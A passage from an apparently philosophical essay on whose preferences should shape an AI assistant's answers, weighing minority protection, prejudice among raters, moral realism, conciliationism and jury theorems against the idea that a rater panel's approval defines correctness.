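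Critics of preserving every view fear that it will give weight to prejudice and factual error. Philosophers have long recognized both as sources of moral disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) lists false factual beliefs, self-interest, bias, lack of imagination and too little reflection among the possible causes.

Methods that give weight to minority preferences can produce harmful answers. Suppose 10% of raters prefer an answer that demeans a religious minority, and 90% prefer a respectful one. A pairwise calibrated collection that picks answers at random would give the demeaning answer to one user in ten. If each group gives one point to its preferred answer and none to the other, the MaxMin rule would give the demeaning answer half the time.

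Defenders of minority protection can reply that this example leaves out the people being demeaned. Suppose those people form a third group, which scores the respectful answer at one point and the demeaning answer at minus ten. The MaxMin rule then produces the demeaning answer only about 8% of the time. Defenders can also point out that majorities have prejudices and interests too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people may resist a plausible moral view because it condemns something they want to do. A majority that benefits from an unfair practice may therefore be a poor judge of which objections are legitimate.

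The other side's best reply is that 8% is still too much, because no group's satisfaction should depend on how often an assistant insults another group. Developers should therefore rule out some answers before combining anyone's preferences. This reply is convincing for the demeaning answer, but it relies on a moral judgment about which preferences deserve weight that the raters' votes don't supply.

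Factual errors, like Farah's belief that the law obliges people to pay a sibling's rent, are easier to deal with, because developers can correct the mistake and ask again. Developers can also test for some kinds of prejudice by changing only the religion in a question and seeing whether the rater's answer changes. A changed answer is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove prejudice, because the rater may know of a relevant difference.

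A view's rarity is a poor test of its legitimacy. Halpern and colleagues score each reward function by how often it disagrees with a randomly chosen person about a pair of answers. They prove that developers can remove extreme outliers with a limited loss of calibration. But a function that agrees with most people on 99 questions and prefers a demeaning answer on the hundredth would have a low disagreement score, while one that consistently opposed slavery in a society that accepted it could have a high score.

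There is no complete, agreed list of what makes a moral judgment defective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of emotion, which some philosophers treat as a distortion and others as a possible source of moral insight. A rater's anger at a racist joke could be either. Developers who exclude a view should therefore state their reason and let people challenge it, especially the people who would lose protection if the reason were wrong.

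### Moral truth and a panel's agreement

Enoch (2008) explains in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* why lasting disagreement doesn't show that moral questions have no correct answers. Ancient Greeks believed slavery was permissible and people today believe it is not, but this shows only that no view of slavery has been universally accepted. The Greeks who accepted slavery may have been wrong. Concluding that there is no truth about slavery requires the further premise that neither side was mistaken, which nobody who believes in moral truth has reason to accept.

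Enoch also distinguishes reasons for tolerance from reasons for belief. A company may have good practical reasons not to tell people across cultures what they owe their relatives, but that doesn't make every view of family duty equally correct.

A stronger argument against moral truth appeals to the best explanation of disagreement. The philosopher John Mackie argued in 1977 that different ways of life explain the differences between moral codes better than distorted perceptions of objective values do. On his account, people approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies, not the other way round. But people's upbringing could explain their beliefs whether or not those beliefs are true. The argument therefore needs a further assumption, such as that people would discover moral truths and agree on them under good conditions.

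Much therefore depends on whether disagreement would persist under ideal conditions, with no ignorance, bias or poor reasoning. Philosophers call such disagreement *radical*. One proposed example comes from the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, who linked violence among White people in the American South to a "culture of honor" that permits harsh responses to insults. Some philosophers argue that better information wouldn't remove this difference in moral views. Others reply that the people involved may not have reflected on their views systematically enough. A dataset like Scruples can't show whether disagreement is radical, because its voters judged stories quickly and in far from ideal conditions.

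Disagreement can still be a reason for doubt. According to conciliationism, people should become less confident when someone equally well informed and equally good at reasoning disagrees with them. If this is right, a 60–40 split among careful, informed raters is a reason for an assistant to sound less certain about the loan. Critics think people can sometimes reasonably keep their original confidence, but neither position implies that the question has no answer.

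Agreement among raters does not show that they are right. Jury theorems, which go back to Condorcet in 1785, give conditions under which a majority is likely to be right. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. A larger panel makes the majority more reliable in the first case and less reliable in the second.

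Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the two usual conditions, independence and competence, are in tension. For example, people who learn from the same sources may become more competent but also share the same mistakes. Competence is also hard to measure on moral questions, because checking how often raters are right requires already knowing the right answers. A separate overview, also called *Jury theorems*, stresses that tracking the truth is a different goal from representing people's views fairly. A panel that represents a society perfectly could still share its most serious mistakes.

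A reward defined by a panel can measure what the panel approves of, but not whether that approval is justified. Suppose developers had trained an assistant on the judgments of ancient Greeks who accepted slavery. If the assistant learned to defend slavery and the panel's approval rose just as the reward model predicted, there would be no overoptimization by the panel's standard, even though the assistant's answers would be morally terrible.

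Anyone who wanted to correct this would need a moral argument for changing the panel, its instructions or the answers it may choose. Critics who deny objective moral truths would also have to defend their choice of panel, because denying such truths doesn't make the Greeks' approval a suitable target.
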